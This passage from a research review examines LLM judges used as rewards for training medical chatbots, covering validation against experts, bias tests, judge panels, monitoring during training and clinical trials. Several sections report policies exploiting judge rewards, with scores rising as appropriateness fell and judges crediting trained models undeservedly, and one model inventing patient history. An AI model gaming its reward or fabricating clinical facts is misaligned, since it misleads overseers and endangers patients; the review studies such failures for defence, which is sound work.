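Pakull and colleagues also examined which decisions would change if a judge replaced the experts. When one of the better judges replaced them in comparing discharge summaries, 41.7% of the winners changed (95% confidence interval 27% to 58%). If the experts were right, each changed winner would train the policy in the wrong direction in DPO. For GRPO, a developer could have experts score several replies to each question, then count how often the judge's scores would reinforce a reply that the experts' scores would discourage.

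### How many replies to grade

The uncertainty in an agreement figure depends on how many replies the experts have graded. If the judge agrees with them on a proportion *p* of *n* replies, the 95% interval is approximately:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge and a strong judge, which agreed with their reference panel about 83% and 92% of the time, respectively.

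| Agreement in the sample | Interval with 100 replies | Interval with 400 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 76–90% | 79–87% |
| 92% | 87–97% | 89–95% |

With 100 replies, the two judges' intervals overlap, and a developer might choose the cheaper judge, believing the two were about equally good. Grading 400 replies halves the width of the intervals and makes it clear which judge is better. Verdicts on the same reply tend to be right or wrong together, so checking 12 criteria on each of 100 replies doesn't provide 1,200 independent tests.

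Even a random sample of 400 replies gives a poor estimate of how often a judge catches rare, dangerous errors. Suppose 1% of replies wrongly tell a parent to wait. A random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none of these errors. A sample of 400 would contain about four, and a judge that missed all four could still agree with the experts on 99% of replies. If the judge caught all four, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 40% to 100%. If it caught 100 out of 100, the interval would run from 96% to 100%, but finding 100 such errors would require grading about 10,000 randomly chosen replies.

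The practical solution is to create dangerous cases deliberately. A clinician takes a sound reply about the baby and removes the instruction to call 111, and the judge scores both versions. The sound versions are necessary because a judge that failed every reply would otherwise get a perfect result. Detection rates can be quite uncertain. For real letters to cancer patients, Pakull and colleagues estimated that their most sensitive judge missed 10% of the serious errors, with an interval of 5% to 18%.

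Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, also planted errors, because their simulated patients stated nearly all medical facts correctly and a judge could look good by accepting everything. The team replaced 292 of 1,786 facts with similar but clinically different ones, such as prehypertension in place of hypertension. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 overall but 0.24 on the planted errors, and the annotators' kappa with each other fell from 0.73 to 0.30. Part of the drop occurs because kappa tends to be low when nearly every item has the same correct answer. The annotators' difficulty still suggests that whoever plants an error should record the correct verdict at the time, because other experts may overlook the error.

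### Changes that should and shouldn't affect the score

MedJUDGE requires every judge to pass three tests, whatever its use:

| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Present the same content in a different order | Under 5% score variance |
| Format | Use a different rating scale and convert the scores | Under 5% variance |
| Length | Correlate scores with length among replies of controlled quality | *r* below 0.2 |

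A judge that fails any of these tests should not be used for the task. Li and colleagues call the pass marks provisional because nobody has calibrated them on clinical tasks, and advise investigating borderline results further. Many current judges might do poorly on the first test. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the discharge summaries in each pair, the six judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of pairs.

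The limit of *r* = 0.2 between length and score looks too high for a judge that gives rewards. At that limit, length explains 4% of the variation in scores, which would hardly affect a report. But if a developer keeps the highest-scored of 16 equally good replies, that reply will on average be 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.35 standard deviations longer than the mean. If replies average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, one round of selection adds 21 words, and training repeats the selection for thousands of questions.

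A second set of tests covers error severity, patient groups, medical specialties, changes over time and self-preference. The severity test has the judge score replies with known errors, and leaving out advice to call 111 should lower the score far more than a clumsy sentence. The patient-group test has the judge score equivalent cases that differ only in details such as race or gender.

A judge needs a separate test of how it scores replies in different languages. In exploratory checks, *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that English replies to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish replies. Translating the rubric into Spanish raised the Spanish replies' scores. A policy trained on the original scores could learn to answer a Spanish-speaking parent in English. The judge also needs testing on the different ways patients write. Shawon and colleagues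 tested a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant. It identified the right medical concept 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with high health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited health literacy. That result concerns a chatbot, but a judge could have the same weakness.

The suggested test for self-preference, which attributes the same text to different models, is less convincing because naming the author made little difference to the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured. Comparing several judges' rankings, as they did, is more likely to reveal the bias.

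### Requirements that rise with the risk

The other MedJUDGE requirements depend on how much harm an error could do:

| | Tier A: research and education | Tier B: a person checks the output before clinical use | Tier C: may directly influence care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | One site | Specialists from several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Second set of bias tests | Where feasible | Critical tests required | All tests and an external audit |
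| Choice of judges | Preferably from a different family than the policy | Panel from several families | Panel from several families |
| Highest error rate for the whole system | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Monitoring | Record and fix the version | Recalibrate every quarter | Continuous, with test cases |

A training judge's score shapes what the chatbot tells a parent, so it makes more sense to classify the judge by the chatbot's use than to put it in a low tier because the parent never sees the score. Triage support is one of Li and colleagues' examples for Tier C.

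The 5% limit is hard to apply to ordinary replies. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so even an excellent judge would differ from an individual physician far more than 5% of the time. The limit is more meaningful for cases with an agreed answer, such as whether a seven-week-old with a temperature of 38.4°C needs urgent advice. Because the limit counts all errors equally, a developer would also need a separate limit for dangerous errors.

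### Editing replies to see what the reward pays for

The answer-editing test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is cheap because it needs no training run, only a few hundred replies from the untrained model. A reworded copy of each reply shows how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. For the fever question, a sound reward should respond roughly like this:

| Edit | Expected change in reward |
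|---|---|
| Reword the reply without changing its meaning | Almost none |
| Remove the instruction to call 111 | Large fall |
| Mention hydration without giving any advice about it | Almost none |
| Recommend an unnecessary scan | Fall |

The medical reward in that experiment failed the last three checks. Testing 300 replies, each with four edited versions, requires 1,500 scores. These would cost about a dollar at the prices Liu and colleagues paid for two inexpensive judges. Making and checking the edits would take additional work.

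The test shows how a policy could raise its reward but not whether doing so will make its replies worse. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in writing, yet after training, appropriateness fell sharply in medicine and rose in writing. A bad result is a good reason to repair the rubric before paying for a training run, but checks during training are still needed even if the result is good.

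### What a mixed panel adds and costs

Judges from different model families may make different mistakes, which a vote can correct. Li and colleagues suggest starting with two families, measuring how much their errors overlap on clinical cases, and adding families until the overlap stops falling noticeably. Three judges with independent errors could meet the 5% limit if each was wrong 13.5% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, under the formula from the MedJUDGE review, each could be wrong only about 7% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that choosing judges from three companies doesn't guarantee a low correlation. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable benefit from their panel of judges, although they used only one way of combining the verdicts.

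*Judging the Judges* tested panels as a source of rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, changing only the judge. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave an overall rating. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench's English conversations before training, and between 0.296 and 0.339 after training with each of five judges. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about half the gain from training with the best judge.

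They then combined two judges and tried two refinements. The first takes account of each judge's confidence. Language models assign a probability to each possible rating, so the researchers could calculate the average rating a judge expected and how widely its probabilities were spread:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4 out of 5 for a reply, and another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has an expected rating of 4 and a confidence of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. Weighting by confidence gives (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, slightly above the plain average of 3.5.

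The second refinement removes replies on which the judges strongly disagree. If their ratings of a reply differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the reply gets the average reward of the remaining replies in its group. This makes its advantage zero, so the policy doesn't learn from it.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
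| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same pair, without strong disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same pair, without strong disagreements | 0.364 |

Simply averaging two judges did worse than using the better one alone. Removing disagreements improved both pairs, by 0.040 and 0.034. The gain was only 0.003 when GPT-4o-mini alone gave the reward and DeepSeek only identified disagreements.

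GPT-4o-mini supplied rewards for training and also scored the finished models, so Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another model family, score the same replies. The best pair still led, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's rewards fell from 0.339 to 0.308 under the new judge, so GPT-4o-mini had probably scored it too highly.

The size of the benefit is less certain. In a test on 1,000 conversations, removing the 5% of replies with the most disagreement gave a score of 0.330, but removing 2% gave 0.273, well below the 0.314 for removing none. It is hard to explain such a large difference from so small a change in the filter unless results vary considerably between training runs. The published intervals for HealthBench reflect the choice of test questions, not that variation. However, the 5% cut-off also worked best for the second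 pair of judges. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain over the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

Emergencies are a greater concern. On 132 conversations about definite emergencies, the untrained model scored 0.381, and all seven trained models in a detailed comparison scored lower. The best pair scored 0.347, and the model trained on DeepSeek's scores alone scored 0.370. A developer choosing between these two by overall score alone would have picked the one that handled emergencies less well.

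Removing replies on which the judges disagree could make this kind of problem worse. In further runs, GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge for 99.6% of the removed replies. One of these replies justified overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, which the rubric explicitly ruled out. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96, so the filter discarded DeepSeek's valid low rating along with the reply. Liu and colleagues warn that filtering could exclude replies in which only one judge has noticed a safety problem. For safety criteria, developers could try using the lower of the two ratings, although the policy would then be trained on more false alarms.

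The panel of two judges cost $4.46 for a run with 6,400 replies, while GPT-4o as a single judge cost $18.42 and produced a worse model. Scoring each batch took about two seconds instead of one, because the system queried the judges in turn. Experts' time will probably be the larger expense, because each judge and the method of combining them need separate validation.

### Checking again as the policy changes

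The weak judge's agreement with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel before training did not show how much undeserved credit it would later give. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides similar evidence. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge related to the training judge passed replies that the main evaluation judge failed. After training, with the same judges and criteria but different replies, this happened on nearly half.

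Developers therefore need to test the judge repeatedly on new replies from the current policy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this every 20 training steps, scoring the same replies with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge credited. It focused on changes in the gap rather than its size, because a judge that is always lenient by the same amount produces a constant gap.

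A stronger judge can share the training judge's mistakes, so people should grade some of the replies too. Two clinicians could each grade 100 randomly chosen replies at each of six stages of training. At ten minutes a reply, this would take 200 hours, compared with 5,300 hours to assess every reply in the earlier example. The first check should come early, because most of the loss of appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* occurred within 50 steps. Mixing in replies from the untrained model, without telling the clinicians which are which, would show whether the replies had changed or the clinicians had become stricter. The clinicians should also grade a separate sample of replies with unusually high rewards, where undeserved credit is likely to be most common. Adding these to the random sample would distort the agreement rate.

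Some of the evidence has to come from outside the rubric. Developers can reserve some physicians' criteria for evaluation and never use them in the reward. They can also have experts or other judges compare replies from before and after training without seeing the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, the panel's majority preferences with and without the rubric agreed only 27.8% of the time.

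The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders, and the results should include ties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a 66% preference for the untrained model, but that figure excludes ties. Across all 300 pairs, the judge preferred the untrained model in 45% and the trained one in 24%, and had no stable preference in 31%.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop training, so that decision has to rely on other signals. The self-internalization gap takes few resources to measure, but expert grades and the reserved criteria can also reveal faults that the rubric omits.

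Developers should set the rule for stopping training before it starts, because good scores later could tempt them to continue. The rule also has to allow for chance. If experts approve about 85% of replies, two separate samples of 100 can easily differ by up to 10 points by chance alone. A reasonable rule might be to pause training after a fall of more than 10 points, grade another 300 replies and stop if they confirm the fall. Grading replies to the same questions each time would usually make smaller changes detectable. Emergencies need a stricter rule, such as stopping if the model no longer sends parents to urgent care in cases where it did before training.

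Li and colleagues also recommend sentinel cases, which are fixed examples with known correct verdicts, and an alert when results on them move more than 5% from the baseline. These cases can show that a company has updated the judge during a training run, which would change the reward even if the policy stayed the same. Because the examples never change, they can't show that the policy has learned to exploit the judge, so developers also need to check the judge on new replies.

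If a developer chooses the best-scoring of several saved versions of the policy, its score will slightly overstate its performance, because it scored highest partly by chance. The final test should use questions that the developer did not use to make that choice.

### What agreement with experts can't establish

A judge could pass all these tests and still reward messages that don't help patients. For example, if the experts overestimate how much of a reply a parent will read, a judge that matches their ratings perfectly will repeat their error in every reward.

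Even the more careful experiments do not answer this question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* assessed single replies, without the follow-up questions of a real consultation, and lists studies with people as a next step. For Tier C, Li and colleagues require prospective assessment in real clinical settings as well as agreement with experts.

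## What has been shown about patients and clinical outcomes

A few research groups have done more than compare judges with experts. Some asked clinicians or lay people to choose between chatbots' conversations, one tested a chatbot with 100 real patients, and a randomised trial in Kenya followed patients' health for two weeks. The studies that came closest to measuring patients' health provide the least evidence about training on a judge's scores, because their models had no such training for medical work.

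### Practising on simulated patients

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that judge-guided training can improve clinicians' assessments of a medical chatbot. The researchers used GRPO to train Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on whole consultations of up to 60 turns, compared with about 12 in similar projects. The policy questions a simulated patient, then submits a diagnosis, an urgency level, a treatment plan and a clinical note. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores the consultation only after that submission.

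Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the roughly 57,000 cases, which cover 81 common reasons for seeking care. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patients, who differ in personality, health literacy and willingness to talk, and reveal background details only when the policy asks. In the published example, a woman with swollen lips takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling, but she mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the policy asks for its name. In 2,583 adversarial cases, some patients play down the symptoms of an emergency or resist advice to go to hospital. One category tests whether the policy checks a patient's age before giving advice that depends on it, the check that matters most for the feverish baby.

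The judge sees the correct diagnosis and management for each case. It rates six areas, each converted to a number between 0 and 1, and the reward combines them:

reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 style) − penalties

| Fault | Penalty | Cases where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing clinical information | 2 | All |
| Recommending something harmful for this patient | 3 | All |
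| Missing an essential screening question | 2 | Adversarial only |
| Missing a warning sign | 3 | Adversarial only |
| Treating the case as less urgent than it is | 3 | Adversarial only |

Suppose a warm, thorough consultation with a baby's parent ends with advice to wait and earns 2.4 points. In an adversarial case, the urgency penalty lowers the reward to −0.6. Perfect communication is worth only 0.33 points, so kindness can't make up for a missed emergency, as it could with an ordinary checklist.

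The design has two weak points. The total penalty is capped at 3, so a policy that has already missed the emergency receives no further penalty for also recommending a harmful drug. The urgency penalty applies only in adversarial cases, which made up 2% of the training mixture. In an ordinary case, the urgency rating is worth at most 0.2 points, although bad advice on urgency would probably also lower the ratings for overall quality and safety.

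Training improved most of what the judge measured. These are the results on 200 new adversarial cases:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, at most minor omissions | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed an essential question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took an action ruled out for the case | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |
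| Response to emotions, out of 5 | 2.74 | 3.57 |

The trained model still missed a warning sign in almost a third of these deliberately difficult cases. Before training, the model rarely underestimated urgency, the fault in the fever example, and it did so no less often afterwards. Liévin and colleagues scored these cases with the same system that had supplied the rewards, and they accept that the results mainly show that the model learned to raise its reward.

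### What clinicians preferred

The more convincing test used human raters. Clinicians had designed a separate set of cases, and physicians compared pairs of conversations from 97 of those cases without knowing which model had produced which conversation. Both models ran inside the same supporting software, which Google's researchers had tuned for the original model, so the physicians' preferences reflect what training added.

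| Quality | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Safety of the treatment plan | 42.3% | 3.1% | 54.6% |
| Natural conversation | 47.4% | 3.1% | 49.5% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 8.2% | 62% |

The physicians saw the greatest difference in how completely the models gathered information, where they favoured the trained model 90.7% of the time. They saw no clear difference in invented facts.

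This result differs greatly from the falls in appropriateness that followed training on ordinary checklists. Liévin and colleagues used a stronger policy, a judge with access to the right answers, large safety penalties and a deduction for long conversations, and they describe their training run as short. Any of these could explain the better result, and their experiments didn't separate their effects.

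Liévin and colleagues compared physicians' preferences with scores from a Gemini judge, which used a separate checklist for each case, and found that the judge was biased towards the trained model. Where physicians preferred the trained model, the judge scored it higher by a median of 0.61 points out of 5. In the 12 cases where physicians preferred the original or had no preference, the judge still scored the trained model 0.31 points higher. The researchers think this is probably because they had optimised the model against similar judges. The judge's scores partly matched the physicians' preferences, since the gap was larger where physicians saw an improvement, but anyone relying on the scores alone would have seen progress almost everywhere.

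One of the published cases illustrates that physicians' preferences have limits too. A simulated 64-year-old man reports that he was twice unable to speak properly that morning. This suggests a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. The original model advised emergency care after one substantial exchange, then invented a medical history for its notes. The trained model asked questions for about ten turns before sending him to hospital, and the reviewing physician preferred the trained model's history and plan.

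Removing the invented history is an improvement. Whether the extra questions would help patients depends on how long they take, whether patients keep answering, and whether the hospital uses the information. A physician reading a finished transcript can't see the patients who give up partway through. Cancer specialists who reviewed other conversations were also concerned that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned that they may have cancer.

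The simulated patients were all English-speaking and based in the United States. Liévin and colleagues say researchers still need to test the trained model prospectively with real patients in clinics.

### Empathy is easier to teach than information

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to interview simulated patients. Another copy of Qwen3-8B acted as the judge, scoring every turn on eight qualities, including safety, information gathering and empathy. An unsafe turn received −1 whatever its other merits. Removing this rule and a similar one for faulty reasoning and inaccuracy raised the share of unsafe responses from 0.8% to 1.8%, or from about four responses to nine on 500 test cases.

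On a benchmark of simulated consultations scored by a language model, training raised Doctor-R1's empathy score from 43.2 to 93.8 out of 100. Clarity rose only from 66.0 to 69.8, and the coverage of its questions from 33.5 to 38.5. Five people without medical training compared its conversations with those of four other models, and most often chose Doctor-R1 for empathy, clarity, coherence and a professional manner. Lay people were a good choice for judging these qualities, although the five were reading about somebody else's illness.

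Two licensed physicians also rated conversations, and Lai and colleagues compared their average scores with the judge's on 40 cases:

| Model | Judge's score, out of 5 | Physicians' score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.38 | 4.05 |
| Doctor-R1 | 3.36 | 4.30 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 3.29 | 4.31 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 3.06 | 3.47 |

The judge and the physicians agreed on which models came second and last, but not on which was best. The paper presents a rank correlation above 0.24 between them as support for the judge, but this is a weak relationship. At that strength, picking the reply the judge scores highest would raise the score far more than the quality. The physicians' high opinion of Doctor-R1 is more reassuring, but the published scores don't include Qwen3-8B before training, so we can't tell from them how much the training contributed.

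An earlier experiment suggests why empathy might improve more than clarity. In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a doctor, a patient and a critic. After each consultation, the critic gave the doctor up to 100 words of feedback, and the doctor tried again. The critic had one of three constitutions, or written guidelines, or none. The first described patient-centred communication in detail, the second described empathy, and the third said only that the critic was advising a doctor.

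They then asked 215 people to compare the resulting conversations. Raters preferred the conversations produced with the detailed guidelines for building a relationship, sharing decisions and responding to emotions, but the guidelines made no clear difference to gathering or giving information. The detailed guidelines did worse than no guidelines at making sure that patients understood how to look after their health, which is the quality most closely related to whether a parent calls 111. Many raters also disliked long or very emotional replies, even when they rated those replies as more empathetic.

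Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate concern by adding sensitive phrases, while exchanging information requires planning and a sense of what the other person knows. Their evidence is thin because they used only two medical cases, with one conversation per case for each set of guidelines. They also gave feedback in the prompt and did not train the model. Since every version received feedback from the critic, the experiment can show that detailed guidelines did little to improve information exchange, but not that AI feedback in general is useless for it.

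*ResidencyRL* reported the opposite pattern. Physicians saw the largest gain in information gathering and no difference in empathy in 62% of cases. Its judge could check the transcript for specific facts hidden in the case, such as a drug name, whereas Redgate and colleagues' critic had to work out from the conversation alone what the doctor should have asked. The two studies used different models and methods, but the comparison fits the agreement studies, in which judges did better when given reference material.

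### A chatbot with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 adults at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient had booked an urgent care appointment and talked to AMIE by text in the five days before it. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received a transcript and a summary before the visit.

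A physician watched all 100 conversations on a shared screen, ready to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, and never had to. The true rate of conversations needing interruption could still be as high as about 3.6%. When the researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three had included it in 75%.

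Three clinical evaluators compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without knowing whose they were. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine patients in person and read AMIE's suggestions beforehand, so the two sets of opinions were not independent.

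Patients were highly satisfied, and their attitudes to AI improved. They answered after the supervising physician had talked to them and corrected any errors, so the ratings reflect both AMIE and the doctor's explanation. The study excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, patients whose primary language was not English, and people whom clinic staff had judged to need emergency care, so it offers little evidence about how AMIE would handle a real emergency.

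The AMIE feasibility study shows that a clinic can use such a chatbot under close supervision and that patients accept it. It had no comparison group, and it did not test judge-guided training. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning, so it did not use the reward model that Palepu and colleagues had built for an earlier version.

DoctorAgent-RL is more relevant, because its developers used GRPO to train it to question patients. Liévin and colleagues report that the developers validated its questioning with real patients. This is evidence about how well a trained model asks questions, but good questions don't necessarily improve patients' health. Lai and colleagues describe a simulated case in which DoctorAgent-RL told a man with a cough that he had a viral infection, without finding out that he had brought up half a litre of blood.

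### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

The best evidence on health outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must look at a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision. Patients never see the tool.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to it. Independent physicians reviewed notes from the visits and looked for errors:

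| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Clinicians with the tool also left out patient education and follow-up plans less often. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

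Korom and colleagues also had language models review the visits. GPT-4.1's reviews showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' reviews, and a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors, compared with 16%. A developer who relied on GPT-4.1 would have overstated the effect on treatment errors by about 70%. Nobody had trained AI Consult against GPT-4.1, so training can't explain the gap, though it might in *ResidencyRL*. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, and related models may have similar standards for good care.

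*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 of the clinics. It involved clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya. The researchers assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 of these officers' patients between April and July 2025, and experts determined which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

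The rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, not a significant difference. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious warnings to be safe and appropriate and linked no serious adverse event to the tool. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group.

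If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer treatment failures with AI Consult to 0.8 points more. The real interval is probably wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small increase in failures or a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, which would matter across thousands of patients.

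Several things could explain why recorded care improved without a visible change in patients' health. Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, and others take longer than 14 days to get worse. Reviewers worked from notes, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote rather than what they did. Individual patients may still have benefited. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer told WNYC that she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect if the tool had not checked her work. The trial can't confirm or refute an account like hers, because one such case hardly changes an average over thousands of visits.

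The trial compares having an AI tool with not having one. Penda gave GPT-4o instructions and examples and did not fine-tune it, so neither study shows what training on a judge's scores would add. They are relevant here because blinded clinical reviewers saw better care while patients' measured health stayed much the same. The best evidence for *ResidencyRL* is also blinded clinicians' preferences.

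### When a good sign misleads

Medicine has had a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, the intermediate measures that stand in for health. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors who had them, and more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. There had been good reason to expect the drugs to save lives, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly.

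Measuring heartbeats more accurately could not have revealed this before the trial. The irregular beats did predict death, but suppressing them didn't prevent it, and the drugs had other effects on the heart that the measure didn't capture.

Even if a judge is accurate, training a model to raise its score may not improve patient outcomes, for two reasons. First, replies that list warning signs might be associated with better outcomes because more capable models tend to write them. Training a weaker model to add the list would raise its score without giving it the knowledge that made the other models safer. Second, training can change things that the score doesn't measure. A model that learns to ask more questions may reach better diagnoses, but more patients may leave before it gives any advice. The score would reflect the better diagnoses, but researchers would have to follow real users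 to detect the dropout.

The comparison with CAST is limited because a drug acts on the body directly, while a parent can ignore a chatbot's reply, ask a relative or call 111 anyway. This makes serious harm from one bad reply less likely, but also makes any benefit smaller and harder to detect.

### What remains untested

None of the studies described here compares patients' health when they use a model before judge-guided training with their health when they use the same model after it. *ResidencyRL* compares a model before and after training, but with simulated patients. The Kenyan trial measures health but does not make this comparison. Jang and colleagues came closest to measuring understanding when they gave 13 students a comprehension test, but none of the students talked to the version of NoteAid-Chatbot that preceded reinforcement learning.

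The effect of judge-guided training on patients' health is therefore unknown. Researchers have had few chances to measure it. In the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed for MedJUDGE, no system that used a judge for training had gone beyond a prototype. The Kenyan result is evidence against a large benefit, but only for one tool, over 14 days, in clinics where trained staff made the decisions. A chatbot that parents use on their own could do more good or more harm than AI Consult, because no clinician checks its advice.

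### A trial that would isolate the effect

A suitable trial would randomly assign people with the same kind of health question to one of four sources of advice:

- existing advice, such as the NHS website and telephone line
- the original model
- the same model after training on an unvalidated judge
- the same model after training on a judge that researchers have validated for this task

The three chatbots would need identical instructions, software and limits on conversation length. Comparing either trained model with the original would show the effect of its training, and comparing the two trained models would show whether validating the judge was worth the effort. The group with existing advice matters because a trained chatbot could do better than the original and still be worse than a good web page. Results can differ between training runs, so the researchers should train several copies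 with each judge and divide the patients among them to avoid relying on one unusually good or bad run.

For parents of feverish children, the trial could measure:

| Stage | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The parent explains in her own words what to do and when | Straight after the conversation |
| Behaviour | Whether and how soon she sought care, and which medicines she gave | Within two days, from call and clinic records where possible |
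| Clinical outcome | Late treatment of a serious infection, hospital admission, death | Within 30 days |
| Harm | Delayed care, wrong doses, needless emergency visits, distress | Throughout |

Needless visits belong in the last row because a chatbot could avoid missing any emergency by sending every child to hospital. The people assessing outcomes should not know which advice a family received.

Each stage requires a different number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs approximately:

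patients per group = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose 60% of parents take the right action after talking to the original model and 70% do after talking to a trained one. Detecting this difference takes about 350 parents per group. Suppose also that 5% of the children whose parents don't take the right action come to harm, and none of the others do. The rate of harm would be 40% × 5% = 2.0% with the original model and 30% × 5% = 1.5% with the trained one. Detecting that difference takes about 10,800 children per group, more than the whole Kenyan trial enrolled. A sensible programme would measure comprehension and behaviour first, and test clinical outcomes only with a model that had improved both.

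The trial would also have to protect the families. Researchers could begin with lower-risk tasks, such as explaining discharge notes, and have a nurse review every conversation in which a child might be seriously ill. Brodeur and colleagues' use of supervising physicians is a useful model, but here the researchers should test what parents have understood before anyone corrects the chatbot, unless an emergency requires immediate correction. Because prompt corrections would prevent some of the harm the trial is meant to count, the researchers should also record what the parent was planning to do when the nurse stepped in.

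The trial could also test the judge. If the researchers keep the judge's score for every conversation, they can see whether the training that raised scores most also improved parents' decisions most. This comparison between randomised groups is more informative than one within a group. Within a group, high scores might go with good decisions only because some parents describe the problem more clearly, which makes both the chatbot's task and their own easier. It would take several trials, with different judges and health problems, to learn whether an increase in score reliably predicts a benefit to patients.
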